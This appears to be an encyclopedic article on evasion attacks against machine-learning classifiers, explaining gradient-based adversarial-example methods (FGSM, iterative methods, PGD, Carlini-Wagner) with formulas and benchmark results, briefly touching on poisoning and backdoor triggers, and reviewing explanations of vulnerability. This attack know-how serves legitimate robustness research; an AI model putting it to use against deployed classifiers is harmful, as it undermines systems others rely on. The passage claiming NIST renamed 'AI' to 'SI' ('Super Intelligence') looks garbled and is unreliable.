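# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers and adversarial examples in the physical world

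## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model misclassify an input by changing the input, without changing the model. For example, a spammer might respell a word to get past a mail filter, or a researcher might alter the pixels of a photograph, by amounts too small to see, until an image-recognition model labels it an ostrich. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and its difference from the original the perturbation. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks, began with email spam in about 2004 and grew very quickly after 2013, when researchers found that deep neural networks were also vulnerable.

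### A spam filter, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate" for a spam filter. The simplest kind of filter, a linear classifier, has a number (a weight) for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and outputs "spam" if the total is above zero. Suppose "lottery" has a weight of +3, "winner" +2, "meeting" −2 and "agenda" −1.5. A message with the first two words scores 5 and goes to the spam folder.

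A training program sets these weights using a large collection of messages that people have already sorted. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is for a given input and class. A common loss function converts the score s into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The lottery message is spam, and the filter gives that class a probability of 0.993, so the loss is 0.007.

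The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each part of the input changes. Training uses the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, but an attacker cannot change the weights and so uses the gradient over the input. For a linear filter, this gradient is proportional to the weights, so words with large weights, positive or negative, change the output most. If the spammer misspells "lottery" so that it no longer matches the filter's vocabulary, and adds "meeting" and "agenda", the score falls from 5 to −1.5, the probability of spam falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The message then reaches the inbox with its pitch intact.

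An ordinary accuracy test does not show whether a mail filter is vulnerable to evasion. It uses new messages from the same source as the training messages, on the assumption that future mail will resemble past mail. Biggio, Corona and colleagues pointed out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017) that this assumption fails wherever an intelligent opponent chooses the inputs.

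### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out much of the field's vocabulary and classified the known attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance on the subject is voluntary. They separate predictive systems, which include classifiers, from generative ones such as chatbots, and group attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen and what they damage.

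In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or altering training data, or by tampering with the model's parameters. In the spam case, someone might plant junk messages marked "legitimate" in the training collection so that the filter ends up with bad weights. Evasion happens once the model is in use and requires control only over the input. Privacy attacks also mostly happen after training, but the attacker wants information and doesn't need a wrong answer. They may want to learn whether a particular person's mail was in the training data, or enough about the model to copy it.

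Vassilev and colleagues classify the damage from attacks using three categories from computer security: availability, integrity and privacy. Evasion violates integrity, since the filter still works for everyone else but fails on the messages the attacker cares about. Poisoning can also violate integrity, or it can violate availability by ruining the model for all its users. A backdoor attack doesn't fit neatly into either evasion or poisoning, because the attacker trains a hidden trigger pattern into the model and later adds the same pattern to inputs, which requires control of both stages. The NIST taxonomy classifies it as poisoning.

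On 9 November 2026 NIST released Special Publication 2400-102, a draft successor to the 2025 edition, which remains the latest final text. Comments are due by 18 December. The draft, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), keeps the old title, and its abstract matches the 2025 abstract almost word for word. The taxonomy still classifies attacks by learning method, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and evasion is still among the keywords. The draft shifts its emphasis to attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce outputs, and adds a separate index for them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", which NIST (2026) spelled out in its announcement as "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page revised in September 2026, has the same term as its heading, so this looks like a change in NIST's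 vocabulary and probably not a new technical category.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters, including the +3 on "lottery". Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of any defence, so white-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which are designed around a defence the attacker knows about. They acknowledge that the assumption is very strong. It is useful for testing, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand attackers who know less.

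In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A spammer might mail a test account and check which folder the message reaches. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. For example, a spammer might know that the filter is linear and works on word counts, but have to estimate the weights from her own mail collection.

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the numbers the model computes with), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They also doubt that anyone attacks from complete ignorance. A person attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels, and if the classifier sorts animals, it was very likely trained on pictures of animals. This seems right, so "black-box" in a paper's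 title can refer to different amounts of knowledge.

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Say a road-sign classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "yield". An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as either of the other signs becomes more probable than "stop", but an attack targeted at "yield" has to make the least probable class the most probable. With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the distinction disappears. In the older security literature, Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or sample, and "error-specific" for an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class.

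### How researchers measure closeness

Most work on images requires the adversarial example to stay close to the original, and three measures of distance are in common use. Take an image of four pixels and a perturbation of (3, 0, −4, 0):

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, here √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, here 4.

The choice of distance measure matters because two perturbations can be the same size by one measure and very different by another. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, adding 2 to every pixel gives an L2 distance of 56, and so does changing a single pixel by 56. But the first perturbation has an L∞ of 2 and an L0 of 784 and would be very hard to see, while the second has an L∞ of 56 and an L0 of 1 and may leave a visible speck. Papers therefore state a perturbation limit,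 usually written ε, together with the measure it applies to, most often L∞.

None of these numbers applies directly to text. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting how many words the attacker may change, since a message that has lost its meaning is useless to the sender.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial examples against learned classifiers to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed soon after. Spammers were already misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate email. The researchers made this systematic for linear filters by changing the words with the largest weights first, so that a few edits would get the message past the filter and leave it readable. The same reasoning suggested a defense, which was to spread the weights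 more evenly during training so that the spammer has to change more words. Several groups proposed rough versions of this defense before 2010.

Meanwhile, spammers were already evading filters without waiting for published research. In 2005 they began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat both.

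Many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers, whose score is not a plain weighted sum, would be harder to fool, and there was some evidence for this. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the model's non-linear transformation, which they thought was too hard to invert.

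An attacker can evade a non-linear model without inverting it. Such a model has no fixed list of weights, but its gradient at any given input shows which features move the score and in which direction, as the weights do in a linear model. Biggio and colleagues, now including Šrndić and Laskov, followed that gradient step by step and evaded both non-linear support vector machines (a standard classifier of the time) and neural networks, on handwritten digits and on PDF malware. The earlier detector had looked robust because it had been tested with an attack suited to linear models. In later work on defences, researchers repeatedly made the same error of trusting a model because a weak attack had failed against it.

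Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues also used gradients in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), but for a purpose unrelated to spam. They wanted to understand what deep neural networks, models that pass an input through many layers of simple computations, had learned about images, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. Biggio and Roli, drawing on a talk by co-author Ian Goodfellow, report that the group expected to see a different background or an altered object. The changes they found were close to invisible.

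The difference in purpose shows in the mathematics. For an image x, a perturbation r, a classifier f and a chosen wrong class l, Szegedy and colleagues set out to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel kept inside its permitted range. The solution is the smallest change, in L2 distance, that produces the wanted mistake. Biggio and colleagues wrote g for the model's score for "malicious", d for a distance and x′ for the changed input, and set out to

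minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (Biggio et al., 2013) describes an attacker who seeks the most confident misclassification possible within a fixed limit on changes to the input, because an input that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli later described the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception about evasion. They argue that small perturbations reveal how sensitive a model is, but a security test should measure how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes. This is hard to dispute for spam and malware. For images, though, keeping perturbations small is useful because it guarantees that the correct label stays the same.

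Szegedy and colleagues found such perturbations for every image they tried, on every network. Their best-known examples used AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time. They altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and it then labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These were changes to digital files. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio studied whether such changes could still fool a classifier after the image was printed and photographed.

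Random noise was far less effective than adversarial distortion. On handwritten digits, an average adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy from near-perfect to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 was many times larger and left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. A plain linear classifier of digits failed at about the same adversarial distortion as the networks, so depth alone does not explain the vulnerability. This fits what the spam researchers had found. Constraining the linear classifier's weights very severely raised the necessary distortion to 0.14, but the classifier then misclassified a fifth of the unaltered test digits.

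Adversarial examples were surprising for two reasons. A network that does well on new photographs can misclassify an imperceptibly altered copy of a photograph it gets right, although people had assumed it would be reliable under such small changes. The same altered images can also fool other networks, whereas one would expect any odd failures to be accidents of a particular training run. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and made adversarial examples for a network trained on one of them. These examples caused 26.2% errors in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, compared with about 2% for unaltered digits. The 5.9% is a weak effect, but when they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused under 3%.

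"Intriguing properties of neural networks" acknowledges that it has no firm explanation for adversarial inputs. It suggests that they are so improbable that a test set practically never contains one, yet so densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies close to almost every image.

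## How a small change is computed from the model's gradient

Szegedy and colleagues could not solve for the smallest misleading change directly, so they used a general-purpose optimisation program to minimise a sum,

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

with every pixel kept in range. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. If c is too large, the perturbation stays tiny and fails to fool the network. If c is too small, the perturbation works but is bigger than it needs to be. They therefore had to repeat the whole optimisation with different values of c for every image, which was slow.

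The methods that followed use the gradient more directly. They are all white-box attacks, because calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. For a deep network, this calculation is called backpropagation. A program runs the network on the image, then works backwards from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how strongly each value in them affects the loss. An attacker continues the calculation back to the pixels, and one backward pass gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.

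### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

A linear classifier shows why the gradient is useful. Suppose it takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the classifier outputs "cat" when the score is above zero. One image scores 0.5. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.005, a little over one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

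Moving one pixel by 0.005 changes the score by only 0.00005. But if the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, all 10,000 effects point the same way, and the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5.

The image now lies exactly on the boundary between the classes, and any slightly larger limit would change its label.

Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.005. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so their effects nearly cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and here comes to √10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.005. To shift the score by 0.5, the random changes would have to be about 100 times larger, or half the brightness range at every pixel. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for linear classifiers in general, the random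 noise needed to change the class is about √d times the smallest adversarial change in L2 distance, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 pixels, √d is 100.

If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average magnitude of m, and each pixel can change by at most ε, the best attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels. With weights of the same size, the score of a 100-pixel image would have shifted by only 0.005.

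The sign of the gradient is the best direction under a per-pixel limit because the pixels do not compete with each other. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i and wᵢ its weight, the score changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can minimize each term on its own. Setting δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ) gives a term its lowest value, −ε|wᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the largest drop possible within the limit. Lecture notes from MIT give the same result, with the signs reversed, for an attacker who wants to raise the score.

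When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best change depends on the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1, and each can move by at most 1. Moving both by the full amount changes the score by 4. Moving them in proportion to their weights, by 1 and 1/3, changes it by only 3⅓, because the second pixel moves less than it could. An L2 limit applies to all the pixels together, and moving them in proportion to their weights is then best.

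### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to deep networks. They treated the loss as if it were linear close to the image, and took one step of the largest permitted size:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x′ is the adversarial image, x the original, ε the most any pixel may change, θ the network's parameters, y the correct class and J the loss. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. The formula has a plus sign because the attacker wants to increase the loss for the correct class.

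The most famous example is a photograph of a panda, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, recognised the panda in the original but classified the altered copy as a gibbon with high confidence. The change to each pixel value was limited to 0.007, which for this network is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

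Goodfellow and colleagues also found that, on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the adversarial images, and a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, and much larger than the one in the panda picture. They defended it by arguing that each pixel of these digits is essentially either ink or blank paper, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of about 87%.

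For logistic regression, the linear model behind the spam filter described earlier, the method finds the most damaging change within the limit. One logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the method only approximates the most damaging change. Many networks are made up of a large number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial copy usually lie on different pieces. The network is also less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one, so the gradient at the original image is an imperfect guide to the loss at the altered image.

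The method's main advantage is that it needs only one backpropagation per image. But it does not guarantee that the altered image will fool the network or that the change is as small as possible.

There are several close relatives. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and steps downhill on its loss:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)).

For an L2 limit, the attacker keeps the gradient's proportions and scales it to length ε:

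x′ = x + ε·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)‖₂.

### Many small steps

If the gradient is reliable only nearby, an obvious remedy is to take a small step, recalculate it and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, called this the basic iterative method:

x′₀ = x,
x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip{x′ₙ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₙ, y))}.

The index n counts the steps, and α is the size of each one. The formula omits θ because the parameters stay fixed during the attack. Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 between 242 and 255.

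Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so that each step moved a pixel by one brightness level, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this number heuristically, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the permitted range, with a few to spare, while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

The extra steps help when, for example, the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter by up to 3 levels and falls after that. With ε = 8, the one-step method uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it brightens the pixel by the full 8 levels, past the peak. The iterative method recomputes the gradient after each step, so it brightens the pixel by about 3 levels and then stays near that value because the gradient changes sign there. This also explains why its perturbations look finer, because many pixels end up well inside the limit.

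Both methods are untargeted. That was enough for digits, but ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, some of which are nearly the same. An attack that makes a network confuse two breeds of sled dog has not achieved much. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also aimed at the class that the network considered least probable for the original image,

y_LL = the class y with the lowest p(y | x),

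where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to class y. For a well-trained network this is usually something very different from the true class, so that a dog might become an aeroplane. Raising the probability of y_LL means lowering its loss, so the update subtracts the step:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip{x′ₙ − α·sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₙ, y_LL))}.

They called this the iterative least-likely-class method and used the same step size and number of steps. At these limits, either iterative method takes 10 or 20 times as much computation as a single step. The finer perturbations these methods produce are also easier to destroy and less likely to fool a different network, which matters for the later sections on printed photographs and transfer.

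### The comparison on 50,000 images

Kurakin and colleagues tested the three methods on digital files before printing any images. They made adversarial copies of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128, and counted how many a pretrained Inception v3 network still classified correctly. They used the two usual measures for ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the network's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy does so if the right class is among its five most probable.

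Even at ε = 2, the one-step method cut top-1 accuracy by about half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then changed little up to ε = 32, before slowly falling to almost zero at ε = 128. The final drop is unimpressive because the method adds a pattern of the full size ε across the whole image, and people cannot recognise the pictures at such large values of ε either.

The basic iterative method caused more misclassifications than the single-step method for ε below 48, but stopped improving as ε grew. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε, while leaving their content intact. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 in all their later experiments, because at that level people see the perturbation as slight noise, if they notice it at all, and the attacks already succeed often.

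They published these results as a graph. A few months later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave exact figures, again measured on 50,000 images, for an Inception v3 network they had trained themselves. On unaltered images, the network's top-1 accuracy was about 78% and its top-5 accuracy was 94%. The fast gradient sign method reduced top-1 accuracy to between 31% and 37% for ε from 2 to 32. The table gives top-1 accuracy for three other methods, with top-5 accuracy in brackets.

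| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% (60.0%) | 27.2% (55.6%) | 27.2% (55.1%) | 29.5% (57.2%) |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% (43.1%) | 28.1% (34.8%) | 26.4% (30.2%) | 25.9% (28.8%) |
| Iterative least-likely class | 23.3% (49.3%) | 5.5% (18.8%) | 1.8% (7.8%) | 0.7% (4.4%) |

The large gain comes from combining many steps with a chosen target. By top-1 accuracy, the basic iterative method, which repeats the step without a target, is hardly better than a single step aimed at the least likely class. It is much better by top-5 accuracy, so when it fools the network, it usually pushes the right class out of the top five. It is not obvious why top-1 accuracy under the basic method stops falling at about a quarter of the images, and neither paper explains it.

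### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, so it explores only one route. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked how much an attacker could be missing. They described the attack as an optimisation problem, which is to find the allowed perturbation δ with the highest loss:

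maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

L is the loss, which the earlier papers wrote as J, and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, for example all those that move no pixel by more than ε. Their method for solving it is known as projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The superscript t counts the steps. The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel limit, projection is the same as clipping, and the formula is then the same as the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point inside the permitted region, often restarting many times and keeping the best result. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that many people treat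 the two methods as identical despite this difference.

Biggio and colleagues had already used projection in 2013, moving the input back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step took it too far from the original. They had also noticed that following the gradient can leave the search stuck in a flat area far from any real data, where the classifier's score is not very informative. To avoid this, they added a term to the objective that drew the search towards known legitimate examples. This made success more likely but required more changes to the input.

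Random restarts are another way to deal with dead ends, and they also let a researcher check how much the starting point matters. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual test images from the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different peaks of the loss, which were about as far apart as random points would be but almost equally high. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find examples with much higher loss than those found by projected gradient descent.

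This is good evidence that the attack does not depend on a lucky start, but weaker evidence that no more damaging perturbation exists, because all the searches used the same method. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the searches could have missed isolated higher peaks. The images were also small and came from datasets with only ten classes.

The extra steps make the most difference on networks trained to resist attack. On such a network for digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 95.6% against the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent lowered it to 93.2% with 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On a similarly trained network for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy was 56.1% against one step, 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20. Testing only with the one-step method would have made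 both networks seem safer than they were. More steps take more computing time, and 100 steps with 20 restarts requires 2,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for the fast method.

### Looking for the smallest change

The methods so far limit the size of the change and do as much damage as they can within that limit. Other researchers returned to Szegedy and colleagues' question of how small a successful change can be. For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer is the L2 distance to the boundary, which is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. In the example with 10,000 pixels, this distance is 0.5/1 = 0.5.

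DeepFool, by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, extends this to networks. It approximates the network as linear, steps to the nearest class boundary, recalculates and repeats until the label changes. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, its perturbations were about 5 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on small images and 10 times smaller on ImageNet, and it ran over 30 times faster than the original optimisation. However, it works only for untargeted attacks.

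Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted targeted attacks with the smallest possible change. They published a year before Mądry and colleagues, and started from the same kind of sum as Szegedy and colleagues:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The constant c now multiplies the second term, and f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class t. Szegedy and colleagues had used the network's ordinary loss in this place. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f and found that the best gave perturbations up to three times smaller than the worst. The one they adopted is

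f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for a road sign are 6 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", and the target is "yield". Then f is 6 − 1 = 5, and it falls to zero when the score for "yield" equals the highest other score. The number κ sets how confident the mistake should be. With κ = 0, going further does not reduce f, while with κ = 3 the search continues until "yield" leads by 3.

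Raw scores work better than the ordinary loss because they change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, whereas the probabilities from a nearly certain network hardly change at first and then change very quickly. With an objective based on probabilities, c must be enormous to start the search, but the same c then drives the search quickly towards the target regardless of the size of the change. In one such case, Carlini and Wagner found that c was about a million times larger than necessary near the end of the search.

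They also needed to keep the pixels in range. Clipping after every step can interfere with optimisation programs that carry momentum from one step to the next. So for the L2 attack they replaced each pixel by ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w, and searched over w:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

The best c is usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner looked for it by repeatedly halving an interval. When comparing objectives, they used 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image, although most runs came close to the best result within the first 1,000 steps.

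L∞ depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so a search that minimised it directly would reduce the change to that pixel, let the change to another grow, and swing back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every pixel whose change exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the search succeeded. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the attack could no longer succeed by changing the remaining pixels.

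They compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. For the sign-based methods, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. When any wrong class would do, the fast gradient sign method, the iterative version and their own L∞ attack all succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.004, or about one brightness level. When the target was a randomly chosen class, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 2% of the images, the iterative version on 99% with an average change of 0.01, and their own attack on all of them with 0.006. When the target was the least likely class, the fast gradient sign method never succeeded, the iterative version succeeded on 98% with an average change of 0.03, and their own attack succeeded on all of them with 0.01.

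So the simple iterative method does nearly as well under a per-pixel limit, where Carlini and Wagner's attack mainly produces a smaller change. Its advantage is clearer in L2 distance, where its untargeted perturbations were about a third the size of DeepFool's (0.32 against 0.91). For L2 and L∞, Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks were 10 times slower than the iterative sign method and typically 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image. That would hardly deter an attacker, but it matters to someone testing a model on 50,000 images or making new adversarial examples at every step of training.

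### The methods in current use

Testing still relies on the same formulas. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says the one-step method takes little computation but is liable to underestimate a model's worst-case vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes Carlini and Wagner's attack as generally stronger than this method but more computationally demanding. The main weakness that researchers have since addressed in projected gradient descent is its fixed step size. *SDM* (2026) calls this suboptimal and credits Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein with recognising the problem in 2020, when they introduced APGD, a variant that adjusts the step size as it runs.

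Many researchers now run AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. It combines two versions of APGD with FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack (*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. Because it doesn't use the gradient, it can still find adversarial examples when a model's gradient is misleading.

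## Why small changes can mislead a classifier

Gradient attacks succeed against almost every ordinarily trained image classifier, but researchers still disagree about why, and more than one explanation can be true. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, and others blamed overfitting or the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Later explanations include networks' near-linear behaviour, predictive patterns that people don't notice, the geometry of high-dimensional data, and the way networks pack many features into few dimensions.

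### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Tiny changes add up in a linear model, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels. Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

If classifiers can be misled because they behave almost linearly, moving an input further in an adversarial direction should keep working. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a test of this on a handwritten digit, varying the step size ε along the gradient-sign direction. The raw class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the labels stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

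They also tried a much less linear model, an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned point. At ε = 0.25 it still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions produced high training error. Averaging many networks gave little protection, as an attack on an ensemble of twelve caused a 91.1% error rate.

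*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* treats the extra non-linearity along adversarial directions as a refutation of the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because the attack only needs the gradient to keep roughly the same direction, and a network's slope can change little across many linear pieces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise a better objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, pointing out that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people ignore.

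### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these patterns are real and help to predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

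E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

The shape of an animal's ears might be a robust feature, while a faint texture in its fur might be useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so a network learns both, and an attacker can mislead it by altering the texture without changing the ears.

To test this, they built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the right answer. On CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

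1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Give each training image a new class, the next one in the dataset's list. Cats become "deer", and deer become "dog".
3. Use projected gradient descent to push the image towards its new class, within an L2 distance of 0.5. Spread evenly, this is about two brightness levels per pixel value.
4. Label the altered image with the new class. To a person, the set now contains ordinary cats labelled "deer" and ordinary deer labelled "dog".
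5. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If the new network had learned what the animals look like, it would have labelled ordinary deer "dog" and scored close to zero. It could only have learned the right answers from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real deer.

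With randomly chosen new classes, accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

### Objections and replies

The random version is flawed because a small perturbation towards "deer" can also slightly strengthen robust deer features, and with random labels the rest of the image has no systematic link to the label that would offset this. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on robust features alone and got 23.5% accuracy from the random set, so a good part of that result may not come from non-robust features. From the fixed-rule set he got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to address this problem. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore the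 more reliable figure.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. With perturbations kept under an L2 limit, the new network classified only 2.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 33.2% for standard perturbations. It had learned the visible content instead, and gave 70.8% of the test images the shifted label.

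He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image was all black or all white, apart from some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a deep network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early left the network robust.

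Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would not remove every adversarial example. They also argued that networks trained on their fixed-rule set follow the perturbations more than the visible content. Nakkiran's runs with standard perturbations gave mixed results. Under the L2 limit, the networks followed the perturbations more, by 33.2% to 27.3%, but under a per-pixel limit they followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

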